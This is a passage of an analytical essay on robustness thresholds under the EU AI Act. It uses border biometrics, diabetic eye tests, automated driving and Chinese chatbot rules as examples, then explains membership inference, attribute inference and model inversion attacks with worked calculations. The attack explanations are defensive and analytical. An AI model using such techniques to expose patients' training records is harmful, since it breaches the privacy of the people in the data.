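This difficulty mostly concerns the Act's cybersecurity paragraph. Faulty thermometers and missing readings don't adapt to defences, so a threshold for faults can reasonably be based on a failure rate measured under realistic conditions. A threshold for deliberate attacks also has to specify the kind of attacker.

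### Tuning to the test

A published threshold gives providers a clear target, but the easiest way to reach it may do little for safety. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), gives the example of a robustness test for a system that detects false complaints. The tester randomly changes 5% of the words in each complaint and checks whether the system's answer changes. If a standard made this test compulsory, providers could train their systems on complaints altered in the same way. The systems would pass, but might still change their answers when someone makes spelling mistakes or rephrases a sentence.

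Providers can also choose a metric that hides a loss of robustness, as balanced accuracy largely did in the Swiss mammography study. Nolte and colleagues call this "robustness hacking", by analogy with research on how developers select favourable fairness metrics. The concern is plausible, but the scale of the problem is unknown because the high-risk duties haven't started and there is no record yet of how providers behave under Article 15.

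To prevent such choices, the ISO/IEC draft requires developers to set and justify their thresholds before the assessment. However, it allows a developer that hasn't set a threshold at the start to set one during design, taking the system's baseline performance into account. The developer could therefore measure the system's performance and then choose a threshold the system will probably meet. Keeping the test data secret would make tuning to the test harder, but the Commission wants standards to contain reproducible tests. One compromise would be to publish the test method but keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly.

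A threshold tied to the state of the art creates a different incentive because it moves. Teichmann argues that acceptable residual risk must shrink as techniques improve, which gives companies a reason to follow safety research. A moving threshold also makes planning harder, since a company that designs a triage model in 2027 and sells it in 2029 can't be sure what level of robustness authorities will expect by then.

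The standard may not change quickly, though. The CEN and CENELEC draft defines the state of the art as generally accepted good practice, which doesn't necessarily include the latest research. Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticise an earlier version of this definition as almost circular, because it is unclear whether standards follow the state of the art or determine it. If good practice means whatever most companies do, the standard won't require any improvement in an industry where no company improves.

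Refusing to set numbers also has serious drawbacks. Without them, an authority that wants to remove a fragile system from the market has to show that its robustness isn't "appropriate", while the provider knows the system better and has written its own criteria. Tamponi and colleagues warn that vague requirements burden providers with interpreting them and leave room for arbitrary choices. Two companies could sell triage models with very different levels of robustness and both claim to comply. A small company might spend heavily on tests that an authority later considers irrelevant.

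The risk of gaming is also a weak argument against official numbers. AESIA's guide and the ISO/IEC draft both let companies set their own thresholds, and a company can choose an easy one. Even an imperfect official minimum would exclude some of the worst products. Galisai (2026) proposes that general standards specify the process and the evidence, while documents for each sector set the thresholds. People who know the likely harms would then choose the numbers, but a standards system that is already late would have to produce many more documents.

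### What form should a threshold take?

A threshold can take several forms. These are examples of what each might require of the triage system.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Fixed floor | It ranks at least 85% of patients correctly with every supported monitor. |
| Margin over the existing procedure | Nurses who use it rank at least 2 percentage points more patients correctly than nurses without it. |
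| Limit on degradation | Its accuracy falls by no more than 5 points when the hospital changes monitors. |
| Stated attack budget | An outsider who can submit 1,000 test cases can't raise a chosen patient by more than one priority level. |
| Documented argument | The provider explains, with evidence, why the remaining risk is acceptable. |

Fixed floors are the easiest to enforce, but the same model can pass in one hospital and fail in another because their mix of cases differs. Suppose the model ranks 95% of simple cases correctly and 70% of complex ones. In a hospital where 80% of cases are simple, its overall accuracy is 90%, and it passes. In one where half are simple, its accuracy is 82.5%, and it fails. Separate floors for simple and complex cases would solve this problem, but each one needs its own justification and enough test data. A floor also gives a provider no reason to improve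 once its model has passed.

A threshold set as a margin over the existing procedure adjusts to the difficulty of the cases, because the system and the procedure are judged on the same ones. It works badly when the existing procedure is poor, since a system that is slightly better than a dangerous procedure may still be dangerous. Detecting a small margin also takes a lot of data. If nurses alone rank 88% of patients correctly and nurses with the software rank 90%, a trial needs about 3,800 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. After a few years, the comparison may become impossible, because few nurses will still be used to working without the software.

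A limit on how far performance may drop works for testing one specific change, such as a new monitor, but it ignores how well the system performed to begin with. The ISO/IEC draft requires developers to consider a system robust for the tested property if its performance drop is below their threshold. Taken literally, this would count the useless melanoma app as robust.

Adding a fixed minimum accuracy excludes the app, but the limit on how far accuracy can drop can still rule out the better of two models if its accuracy starts higher and falls further. A better rule would set a minimum accuracy for each condition and treat a large drop as a reason for further tests rather than automatic rejection.

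An attack budget makes a claim about security testable. In the benchmark for web agents, for example, the attacker could query the defended system for up to 10 rounds. But the result doesn't cover attackers with more time, better access or a new method. Budgets also go out of date as attacks get cheaper. Expressing them in money would help, because €10,000 buys a stronger attack when tools improve. However, tests from different years would no longer be comparable.

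Only a documented argument can cover everything, including design guarantees and rare failures that no affordable test could rule out. It is also the hardest to check. Two assessors may reach opposite conclusions about the same document, and possibly no one outside the company will read it before the sale. It therefore seems best to use written arguments to supplement numerical thresholds. The triage provider could meet a minimum standard for each common fault and withstand attacks up to a stated budget, then argue in writing only about the risks that those tests don't cover.

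## How should the required level depend on context?

According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, high-risk systems vary so much that "prescriptive metrics or uniform thresholds cannot work". This is plausible for the AI Act as a whole, which covers uses as different as lifts and job applications. But regulators have set numbers for some uses of AI in border control, medicine, driving and chatbots, and these cases help show when a number is possible.

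### Error limits at Europe's borders

The Entry/Exit System (EES) replaces passport stamps for non-EU visitors on short trips to the Schengen area. It stores a facial image and four fingerprints, which software compares with those of the person at the border. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) limits how often this software may be wrong. Verification checks a traveller against their own record, while identification searches the whole database for a match.

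| Task | Data | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Fingerprints | 0.05% | below 0.5% |
| Verification | Face | 0.05% | below 1% |
| Identification | Fingerprints | 0.1% | below 1.5% |
| Identification | Face and fingerprints | 0.1% | below 1% |

Each limit on missed matches applies at the stated rate of false matches, so a supplier can't meet one limit by exceeding the other. The software could accept about five of 10,000 impostors trying to use other people's records, but would have to recognise more than 9,900 of 10,000 genuine travellers. The Commission doesn't explain why it tolerates so many more missed matches than false ones. A plausible reason is that a border guard can check the passport of a traveller the software rejects, whereas an impostor it accepts may go unnoticed.

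Identification is much harder than the percentages suggest. In a database of 50 million records, each search makes 50 million comparisons. If each comparison had a 0.05% chance of a false match, as in verification, a single search would return about 25,000 wrong people. Assuming independent comparisons, keeping the chance of a false match at 0.1% per search requires an error rate per comparison of about

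0.001 / 50,000,000 = 1 in 50 billion

The same face-matching software therefore needs a far stricter cut-off for identification, and the cut-off has to become stricter as the database grows.

These error rates are unusually easy to measure. To count false matches in identification, the system leaves out the traveller's own record and searches the rest, so any match must be wrong. To count missed matches, it searches again with the record included. eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and police databases, must measure these rates at least once a month on a representative sample of real crossings. The rate of missed matches in verification is slightly less certain, because a few of the travellers the system treats as genuine may be impostors.

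The Commission adopted the limits in line with the opinion of the Smart Borders Committee, whose members represent national governments. Public authorities therefore wrote the requirements for a system they would buy and use themselves, whereas under the AI Act the seller usually sets the threshold.

There is less evidence on how well the limits have worked. Before the launch, eu-LISA and the Commission's research centre tested the matching software on nearly 500,000 real records from the EU's visa database. eu-LISA's privacy notice, *Protection of Your Personal Data*, explains that synthetic data would have been less reliable and might have led to discriminatory results. Its March 2026 policy brief, *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU*, mentions the test but doesn't give the error rates.

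The EES began operating in October 2025. For that year, eu-LISA reported that the system was available 98.13% of the time and that a technical limitation had prevented it from measuring response times. Its performance indicators for the system didn't include matching errors. According to eu-LISA (2026), the quarterly statistics cover refusals of entry, revoked and extended stays, and travellers exempt from giving fingerprints. Outsiders therefore can't use these reports to check whether the software meets its limits.

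Matching software that meets every error limit is still of little use if border guards have to turn it off, and this has been the main problem at the borders. Macdonald (2026), in *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*, reported in August that authorities were switching the system off when too many travellers arrived, which meant they couldn't collect biometric data. By September, officials had informally allowed nine countries to delay full biometric checks, as Liang (2026) reported in *EES lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*. The causes are disputed. Biometric Update's *EES faces fresh political pressure despite security gains* quotes the responsible commissioner, who blamed staff shortages and inadequate airports, and a reporter, who blamed slow kiosks.

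The limits also apply to averages over all travellers. Suppose 5% of travellers have worn fingerprints, and the software fails to match 5% of that group and 0.25% of everyone else. The overall rate is 0.49%, just within the limit, even though people with worn fingerprints are 20 times as likely to be rejected.

### A test for diabetic eye disease

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI device to detect retinal damage caused by diabetes without a doctor interpreting the images. The software examines retinal photographs of adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with the eye disease. It either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

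The developer tested IDx-DR on more than 900 adults with diabetes and compared its results with a gold-standard diagnosis. The developer had set goals of 85% sensitivity (recall) and 82.5% specificity in advance. The Academy reports that the software achieved 87.3% sensitivity and 89.5% specificity, and the University of Iowa (2018) confirmed that it had exceeded all its goals.

A measured sensitivity only slightly above the goal leaves some doubt about whether the true sensitivity meets it. A later version scored 87.69% on data from the same trial, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 92%, according to Innolitics' *K213037 · Digital Diagnostics, Inc.* (2022), a consultancy's summary of the FDA file. Its true sensitivity could therefore be below the 85% goal.

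A competing test, AEYE-DS, had to meet a stricter kind of goal. Innolitics' *K221183 · Aeye Health, Inc.* (2022) lists its goals as more than 82% for sensitivity and more than 87% for specificity, and a fuller summary from Innolitics shows that the lower confidence bound had to exceed these figures. This can make a lower threshold harder to meet. In a trial with 57 diseased patients, for example, detecting 49 would give a measured sensitivity above 85%, but the software would have to detect 53 to bring the lower bound above 82%. In a study of 531 people, AEYE-DS achieved 92.98% sensitivity and 91.36% specificity.

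The two companies set different goals for almost the same task, and the FDA accepted both. Its regulation for this type of device requires clinical testing but doesn't specify a minimum sensitivity. The American example therefore only partly contradicts Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. Regulators can hold a medical product to a number fixed in advance, but the FDA didn't impose the same number on every product.

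The existing level of care also made these goals easier to justify. Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* quotes an FDA official who said that about half of patients don't see their eye doctor every year. If 100 patients have the disease and 50 of them skip the examination, even a perfect eye doctor would find only 50 cases. Giving the 50 who skipped it a test with 87% sensitivity at their family doctor's surgery would find about 43 more. The trial measured detection, however, and patients benefit only if they then go to a specialist.

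Once IDx-DR was on the market, it became a baseline itself, and the FDA judged the later version by its equivalence to an earlier one, using data from the original trial. This saves the cost of a new trial, but developers can adapt to test data that is used repeatedly, and the trial's patients may no longer resemble current ones.

### A model driver and a bank of questions

UN Regulation No. 157, which governments agreed in 2020, covers cars that can keep to their lane on a motorway without constant supervision. It sets specific requirements for some hazards. For the others, the system must reduce the risk at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could.

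The regulation's guidance represents this driver with a simple model. When another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres before it begins to slow down. Engineers can simulate thousands of such situations and work out which collisions the model driver would have avoided. If the automated system crashes in a situation where the model driver would not have, it has performed worse than the model.

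Comparing a system with a model driver avoids having to find a suitable human, because the model driver is always attentive and never varies. But the model only reacts, whereas a good driver often notices a neighbouring car drifting and slows down early. A system could therefore match the model and still be worse than a careful person. Simulations also can't establish the crash rate on real roads.

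China has set pass rates for a much broader task. In 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published security requirements for generative AI services such as chatbots. The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions about listed risks, including discrimination and threats to state power, and tests the service on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

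The two limits on refusals work like the paired error limits at the EU's borders, because a chatbot that refused everything would meet one limit but fail the other. But the providers write the questions, so the pass rates are difficult to compare. A weak model could score 95% on easy questions, while a better model scored 88% on hard ones and failed. The Chinese government can also decide which political answers are acceptable, so a pass rate of 90% measures agreement with the government. That is a doubtful model for a law meant to protect fundamental rights.

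### What hiring and credit scoring lack

These examples suggest that a numerical threshold is easier to set when the task is narrow, people agree on the right answers, the provider knows who will use the system or be affected by it, and there is an existing procedure to compare the system with.

| Use | Task | Right answer | Population | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border matching | Narrow | Nearly always known | Short-stay visitors | Passport checks |
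| Diabetic eye test | Narrow | Gold-standard diagnosis | Adults with diabetes | Specialist examinations |
| Motorway driving | Fairly narrow | Whether a collision occurs | Motorway traffic | Model driver |
| Chatbot content | Broad | Set by the authorities | Anyone | None |
| Credit scoring | Narrow | Known only for loans granted | Changes with the economy | Earlier scoring methods |
| Hiring | Varies by job | Disputed | Changes with each vacancy | Recruiters, whom few firms test |

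Hiring is the harder of the two test cases. Suppose a standard required every hiring system to identify 80% of good candidates. A warehouse might define a good candidate as someone who stays for a year, while a law firm might use a partner's rating after two years. Both systems could score 80%, but the scores would measure different things. Neither employer would know how the candidates it rejected would have performed.

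A higher accuracy threshold could make hiring less fair. If managers give women lower ratings for the same work, a system that predicts those ratings more accurately will reject more women. The agreed right answers used to judge accuracy therefore have to be fair as well as measurable.

A standard could still set numerical limits for some parts of the task. It could limit how often the software misreads a qualification on a CV, since anyone can check the document. It could also require developers to change only the name on thousands of CVs, and set a limit on how far the candidates' rankings may move as a result. Neither test would show that the system chooses good employees, but each would exclude some bad products.

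Credit scoring is more promising, because lenders broadly agree on what repayment means and already have years of records. A regulator could require predicted default rates to match actual ones among people who receive loans. A bank could get the missing evidence on rejected applicants by lending small amounts to a random sample of them. If 160 out of 200 repaid, that would suggest that about 80% of similar applicants would have repaid, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 85%. But the experiment would leave the bank with 40 bad loans and 40 people with debts they couldn't repay. A recession could also make the results out of date.

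Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are therefore right that one accuracy threshold can't cover all high-risk uses. But their conclusion is too strong when applied to individual uses. Even if a use is unsuitable for an overall threshold, it may contain smaller tasks that are suitable for one.

### One general rule or a threshold for each sector

The simplest design is a general rule under which each provider chooses and justifies its own level. Its great advantage is that it applies to new kinds of product immediately, before a committee has written a standard, and lets a hospital and a bank use completely different tests. Tamponi and colleagues report that the Commission's research centre favours a small set of general requirements, with additions for particular sectors only where strictly necessary.

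It also wants the general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough to guide specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one text can be both general and prescriptive enough to do this. They point out that the Commission's formal request to the standards bodies leaves more room for specialised standards, and calls for at least a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them. A vague general rule is hard for providers to apply and for authorities to enforce.

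Thresholds set by people who know the sector would be easier to enforce, and they would let a hospital compare two triage products on the same test. The EES limits show that such thresholds are feasible when a public body controls both the requirements and the data.

The main danger is capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to control them. The companies that sell hiring software know the most about it, and they have an incentive to propose a threshold that their own products already meet. They might also propose an expensive test that a new competitor can't afford. A general rule gives them less opportunity to do this because it contains no number to influence, though large companies can still try to keep it vague.

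The effect on small firms depends on who pays for the test. A start-up would struggle to fund a trial with 900 patients. But a public test with a known pass mark could cost the start-up less than designing its own test under a general rule.

Someone independent also needs to measure whether systems meet the thresholds. In its brief, eu-LISA argues that developers' own tests are rarely comparable, and that private laboratories can have conflicts of interest. The EU has no equivalent of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has tested biometric products for some 30 years. European authorities therefore rely mainly on NIST's results, although NIST designs its tests around the needs of American agencies and might stop publishing the results abroad. eu-LISA recommends a European testing platform, which would probably bring it work, but its point about dependence on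 NIST is sound.

Limits can also become outdated. The Commission set the EES limits in 2019, more than six years before the system began operating, and the decision's two articles set no review date. A limit that was demanding when officials wrote it may be easy to meet by the time anyone applies it. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring a review every two or three years, but each review would give companies another chance to lobby.

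### Shared principles, sector standards and a living repository

Tamponi and colleagues propose combining general and specialised rules in layers. General standards would define common terms, principles and the minimum evidence that every provider must produce. Standards for each field would list the disturbances that matter there, with their causes, the stage of development at which they arise and ways to reduce them. The European standards bodies would also maintain a repository of tests, benchmarks and good practice, updating it with suggestions from providers and others.

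For the triage model, the general standard might require the provider to state which errors matter and under which conditions it has tested for them. A standard for emergency medicine could list missing pulse readings, new monitors and flu seasons among those conditions. The repository might offer test records from 20 hospitals, with a warning that they include few children. If a new type of monitor caused unexpected errors, a provider could submit a test for it without waiting for a new edition of the standard.

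This scheme is attractive because each part can change at its own speed. The meaning of "robustness" should stay the same for years, while Tamponi and colleagues warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. The scheme could also help small firms, which could reuse tests instead of inventing them. The repository would include guidance to help providers choose a suitable regulatory sandbox, in which national authorities let companies test AI under supervision.

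The repository's biggest weakness is that providers' contributions would only be informative until the standards bodies adopted them. Only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, so a company that used a newer, better test would get no legal benefit from it, while a competitor using the outdated test in the standard would still get the presumption. The standards could require providers to use the current version of the repository, but that would give whoever edits it the power to change legal obligations, and the Commission would probably want to approve each change.

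Maintenance is also difficult. Tamponi and colleagues note that a catalogue of tools and metrics from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is already out of date. The EU funded a biometrics testing platform called BEAT, which eu-LISA describes as pioneering, but nobody supports the software any longer. One encouraging precedent is the University of Bologna's series of fingerprint-matching competitions, which began in 2000 and later became a permanent service to which developers can submit their software at any time.

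BEAT's testing method is worth copying. Developers submitted their algorithms to a trusted host, which ran them on test data the developers never saw. This discourages tuning to the test and, if the host is secure, protects the people in the data.

The proposed layered scheme is untested, and it would add to the work of standards bodies that are already late. It would be sensible to start with thresholds for a few uses that meet most of the four conditions, such as medical imaging, and to require common tests and published results for other uses. Those results might eventually justify a threshold for credit scoring, but they may never justify one for the whole task of hiring.

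### The same classifier for triage and for diagnosis

Even within one sector, a single threshold may be too crude. eu-LISA gives the example of biometrics, where a handwritten signature is enough to confirm a package delivery, but a bank might want ten fingerprints and an iris scan before opening a high-security safe.

A skin cancer classifier could likewise be used to order a waiting list or to make the final diagnosis. It makes the same mistakes in both roles, but their consequences differ. Suppose it misses a share m of cancers, and a doctor later corrects a share c of those misses. Let d be the harm from a delayed diagnosis and h the harm from a cancer that nobody finds in time. The expected harm per patient with cancer is

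m × (c × d + (1 − c) × h)

If society accepts an expected harm of at most A, the classifier's miss rate must satisfy

m ≤ A / (c × d + (1 − c) × h)

For example, suppose an undetected cancer counts as 100 units of harm, a delay counts as 2, and the acceptable limit is 1. These values are invented, but they show how much the required recall can depend on how a system is used.

| Use | Misses that a doctor corrects | Required recall |
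|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis without another check | 0% | 99% |
| Waiting list, with careful review of every patient | 95% | 85.5% |
| Waiting list, with hurried review | 60% | 97.6% |

A classifier with 90% recall would be acceptable for the waiting list if doctors reviewed every patient carefully, but not for the other two uses. Human review can therefore justify a much lower threshold, but only if doctors catch the software's mistakes. A provider that relies on review should have to measure how many of those mistakes doctors correct, including when they are busy and have already seen the software's answer.

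The required recall also depends on how severe and reversible the harm is. If the cancer grew slowly, both kinds of harm would be smaller and the required recall would fall. In an emergency department, a delay of a few hours can be nearly as harmful as a complete miss. If the delay counted as 80 units instead of 2, the required recall would be 98.8% even with careful review, almost as high as for a final diagnosis. Calling a product "triage" is therefore a poor reason to accept lower accuracy.

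False alarms need a separate limit. On a waiting list, a false alarm gives a healthy person an early appointment and makes someone else wait longer. In a final diagnosis, it could lead to an unnecessary and irreversible operation, so diagnosis should usually require higher specificity unless a biopsy confirms the result before surgery.

An app that triages photographs of moles may need less accuracy on ordinary images than a hospital's diagnostic system, but more resistance to manipulation. Patients have little to gain from a false diagnosis of cancer, except in occasional cases of insurance fraud, but someone who wants an earlier appointment has an obvious reason to darken a photograph before sending it to the app. If nurses take all the photographs with the hospital's own camera, patients have few opportunities to alter them. An app that accepts photographs from anyone also lets outsiders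 query the model repeatedly and look for traces of the patients whose images were used to train it.

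## How do exploratory attacks reveal training data?

Training leaves traces of individual patients in a model because it runs the same records through the model many times, adjusting the model to reduce its loss on them. The finished model therefore tends to fit those records better than similar ones from outside the training data. For most records the difference is tiny, but for some it is large enough to detect.

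### Which records leave the clearest traces

Suppose the hospital triage model's training data includes thousands of middle-aged men with chest pain, nearly all ranked as priority two. Removing one of them would barely change the model. The data also includes one diver who came in with a rash and aching joints and needed immediate treatment for decompression sickness. No other record links this combination to an emergency, so the model can rank the diver correctly only by memorising the case.

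Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure memorisation as the difference that one record makes to the model's answer on that same record:

memorisation = P(correct if trained with the record) − P(correct if trained without it)

If models trained with the diver's record rank him correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so 10% of the time, his score is 0.85. A typical chest pain patient would score close to zero. To estimate these scores for ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of the photographs. About 32% of the photographs scored at least 0.3, and the high-scoring ones were a mix of unusual and mislabelled pictures.

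Developers can't simply train models not to memorise. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that when rare cases make up a large part of the data, a model has to memorise them to come close to the best possible accuracy. A triage model that had not memorised the diver's case, for example, might fail the next diver. Feldman and Zhang found some support for the paper's argument. When they removed the memorised 32% of ImageNet, accuracy fell by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number of photographs at random. They also found 1,298 test photographs that each depended strongly on a single training photograph.

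Training also can't distinguish a useful rare case from a mistake. If a nurse once entered priority one for a sprained wrist, that record looks as unusual as the diver's, and the model may memorise both. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) added 1,000 unusual images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 to test how exposed such records are. Images from a slightly different source were easier to identify as training data than ordinary ones, and images with random labels were much easier still.

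Repetition can also expose a record, because each copy trains the model further on the same content. The measure above can miss this. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) reports that template text with many near-duplicates gets low memorisation scores. This makes sense because removing one copy leaves the others in place. If a patient visited the emergency department 20 times, the provider would need to remove all 20 records to see how much the model had retained about that person.

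Comparing a model's accuracy on training data and new data can be a misleading test of whether it reveals its training data. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained CIFAR-10 models that were right on 99.9% of training photographs and 93.6% of new ones. That gap looks modest, but the average loss was 71 times as high on the new photographs because the models were extremely confident about the training photographs. Carlini and colleagues found models with identical accuracy gaps, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable as another.

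### Four families of attack

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of leak, and attribute inference and data extraction as stronger attacks. Model inversion lies somewhere between them, and researchers use the term inconsistently.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker learns | Who may be harmed |
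|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A full record | Whether it was in the training data | People whose presence there is sensitive |
| Attribute inference | Part of a record | A missing detail, such as a diagnosis | People in the data and others like them |
| Model inversion | A class or output of the model | Typical inputs behind it | People whom those inputs identify |
| Data extraction | Often little beyond access | The content of training records | People whom the records describe or mention |

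CEN-CENELEC's draft European cybersecurity standard, *Artificial intelligence*, which went out for enquiry in May 2026, lists membership inference and model inversion as confidentiality attacks. It also lists model extraction, which copies the model. A copy doesn't directly reveal anyone's record, but it lets the attacker study the model without sending more queries to the provider.

In membership inference, the attacker already has the record, so the harm comes from what its membership in the training data implies about the person. If a hospital trained a model only on people with HIV, anyone who confirms that a neighbour's record was in the data learns that the neighbour has HIV. Membership in the triage model's data would reveal much less, since most people visit an emergency department at some point. But the attacker could make up a plausible record of the neighbour arriving with an overdose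 and test whether that exact visit was in the data.

In attribute inference, an attacker who knows most of a record fills in each possible value of the missing field and compares the model's answers. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared such attacks with imputation, a standard statistical method that fills gaps in data from known patterns. Three published attacks did worse in three of four tests than always guessing the most common value. A fourth attack, which also used those known patterns, was about as accurate as imputation, which did not use the model.

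The model was more useful to attackers who had little data of their own. In one test, they had to pick the 100 hospital patients in Texas most likely to be Hispanic.

| Records the attacker already had | Imputation without the model | Attack using the model's answers | Attack using its internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% correct | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

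An attacker with 5,000 similar records gained almost nothing from the model, while one with 50 records and access to the model's internals doubled their success rate. A provider that publishes its model's parameters therefore reveals more about its training data than one that only answers queries.

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the name "model inversion" in a study of models that recommend a dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose depends partly on a patient's genes, so an attacker could try to infer a genetic variant by running the prediction backwards. The attacker in the study knew a patient's actual dose and some background, such as age and height. The attacker tried each variant in the model, compared the predicted dose with the actual one, and weighted the result by how common the variant was.

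Here is a simplified case with invented numbers. A patient takes an unusually low dose. Among similar patients, 35% have variant G/G, 40% have A/G and 25% have A/A. Judging by the model, such a low dose has a probability of 5% with G/G, 20% with A/G and 60% with A/A. The chance that the patient has A/A is then

0.25 × 0.60 / (0.35 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60) ≈ 61%

The attacker went from 25% to 61% without seeing any genetic data. In the real study, the attack was up to 22 percentage points more accurate than guessing from how common the variants were, and only about 5% less accurate than a model built specifically to predict them.

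Researchers would now usually call this attribute inference, and more often use "model inversion" for attacks that reconstruct what a typical member of a class looks like. A later attack by the same group, summarised in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, exploited the confidence values that many models return with their answers. The harm depends on the classes. The typical input for "melanoma" is a generic dark mole that identifies nobody, but in a face recognition model each class is one person, so the typical input may be a recognisable portrait.

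Data extraction recovers individual training records rather than averages. It is mainly a concern for models that generate text or images, because a triage model that only returns a number from one to five has few ways to reproduce a patient's record. The attacker collects many outputs and must identify which are copies of training data. Membership inference can do this, which is why Carlini and colleagues describe it as a foundation for extraction. Extraction can also harm people who never supplied any data, such as a relative whose name and illness appear in a patient's notes.

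### Leakage about a person and knowledge about a population

A useful medical model has to reveal something about patients in general. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) use smoking to illustrate this in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*. Medical research has established that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr S smokes can infer that he has a higher risk. But the research did not violate his privacy, because its conclusion would be the same if he had never been born. Bun and colleagues argue that calling this a breach would "define science to be a privacy attack".

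A simple way to separate the two kinds of leak is to run the attack on people in the training data and on similar people outside it. If it works equally well on both groups, it exploits a pattern in the population. Any extra success on people in the training data comes from their own records. In the warfarin study, the attack was only about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others. It therefore relied mostly on the general relationship between genes and dose, and a patient who had withheld their record would have been almost as exposed.

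Jayaraman and Evans cite the opposing view that an inference counts as a privacy risk if the model makes it more accurate, whether or not the person's data went into training. An employer who uses a published model to guess which applicants carry a genetic disorder can harm people whose data the provider never had. It is also harder to separate facts about a group from facts about its members when the group is small. A pattern among the four patients of a rare-disease clinic comes close to describing each of them, unlike a pattern among a million smokers, which identifies nobody.

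The distinction still matters because the two leaks need different remedies. A provider can reduce how much its model retains about particular records, but it can't remove the link between genes and dose from a warfarin model without making the model useless. The only protection against that kind of inference is to limit who may use the model and for what. The rest of this section concerns leakage about individuals, which membership inference measures most directly.

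### Membership inference as a statistical test

Carlini and colleagues define membership inference as a game. A referee trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data or a new one from the same source. The attacker may query the model and collect similar data, then has to say whether the record was in the training data.

The simplest strategy uses the loss. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p, the loss is usually −ln p, so it is about 0.02 when p is 98% and 0.69 when p is 50%. The attacker picks a single cut-off and says that every record with a lower loss was in the training data.

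This attack works poorly because records differ in difficulty. A clear photograph of a lorry has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, while a blurred one may have a high loss even if it did. Carlini and colleagues looked at the 1% of CIFAR-10 photographs with the lowest losses, which this attack would rank as most likely to be training data. Only 48% of them were in the training data, slightly worse than chance. The attack was much better at ruling photographs out, since none of the 1% with the highest losses were in the training data.

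A better test asks how surprising the model's answer is for this particular record. It compares two explanations, one in which the record was in the training data and one in which it wasn't:

likelihood ratio = P(observed score if the record was in) / P(observed score if the record was out)

A ratio of 1 means that the score gives no evidence about membership, and a ratio of 1,000 means that the score is 1,000 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. The attacker flags every record whose ratio exceeds a threshold. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, no other test based on the same score can find more members at the same false positive rate. In practice, the attacker has to estimate both probabilities, so the test's accuracy depends on the quality of those estimates.

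Carlini and colleagues convert p into the score ln(p / (1 − p)) because its values roughly follow a bell curve. They can then describe each of the two explanations with just an average and a standard deviation. Suppose the triage model gives the correct priority a probability of 98% for both the diver and a chest pain patient, a score of about 3.9. For the chest pain patient, models trained with the record have an average score of 4, and models trained without it average 3.5. For the diver, the averages are 4 with the record and 0 without it. If all the curves have a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1 for the chest pain patient and about 1,900 for the diver. A single cut-off on the score would treat the two patients alike, although only the diver's result is strong evidence of membership.

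### Reference models and what they cost

The attacker trains substitute models, known as reference models or shadow models, to find out how a model would treat the diver with and without his record in its training data. The substitutes should resemble the target in design and use similar data. Each one trains on a random half of the attacker's records, so each record is used to train about half of the models. The attacker then compares how the models trained with the diver's record and those trained without it score that record.

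Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models for most of their tests. Each CIFAR-10 model took six minutes to train, so training all 256 would take about 26 hours on one machine. The same models can be used to test thousands of records. But if the target took a week to train, training 256 reference models like it would take almost five years on one machine. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes the computation as prohibitive for large modern models, even though a few dozen reference models are typically enough for reliable estimates.

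Another drawback of the full "online" attack is that the attacker must train new reference models for each new batch of targets, because some of these models must include the target record. An "offline" version needs less computation because it uses only models trained without the record, and measures how unusual the observed score would be for such a model. Carlini and colleagues found that it worked nearly as well. Jebreel and Sánchez found a much larger difference between the two attacks when developers had trained the target model to avoid overfitting, and in their best-trained CIFAR-10 models the offline attack did no better than guessing.

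Another method, RMIA, compares the target record with many other records from the population. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) explains that this reduces the confusion caused by easy non-members and hard members, even with few reference models. Jebreel and Sánchez report that RMIA doesn't outperform the likelihood-ratio attack when the attacker can use more than 128 reference models.

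The attacker can succeed with an imperfect imitation of the target. When Carlini and colleagues attacked one image model using reference models of a different design, the share of members they found fell only from 5% to 4%. Training the reference models on separate data from the same source made no difference, but data from a different source weakened the attack. A rival hospital would therefore be much better placed to attack the triage model than a stranger with no patient records.

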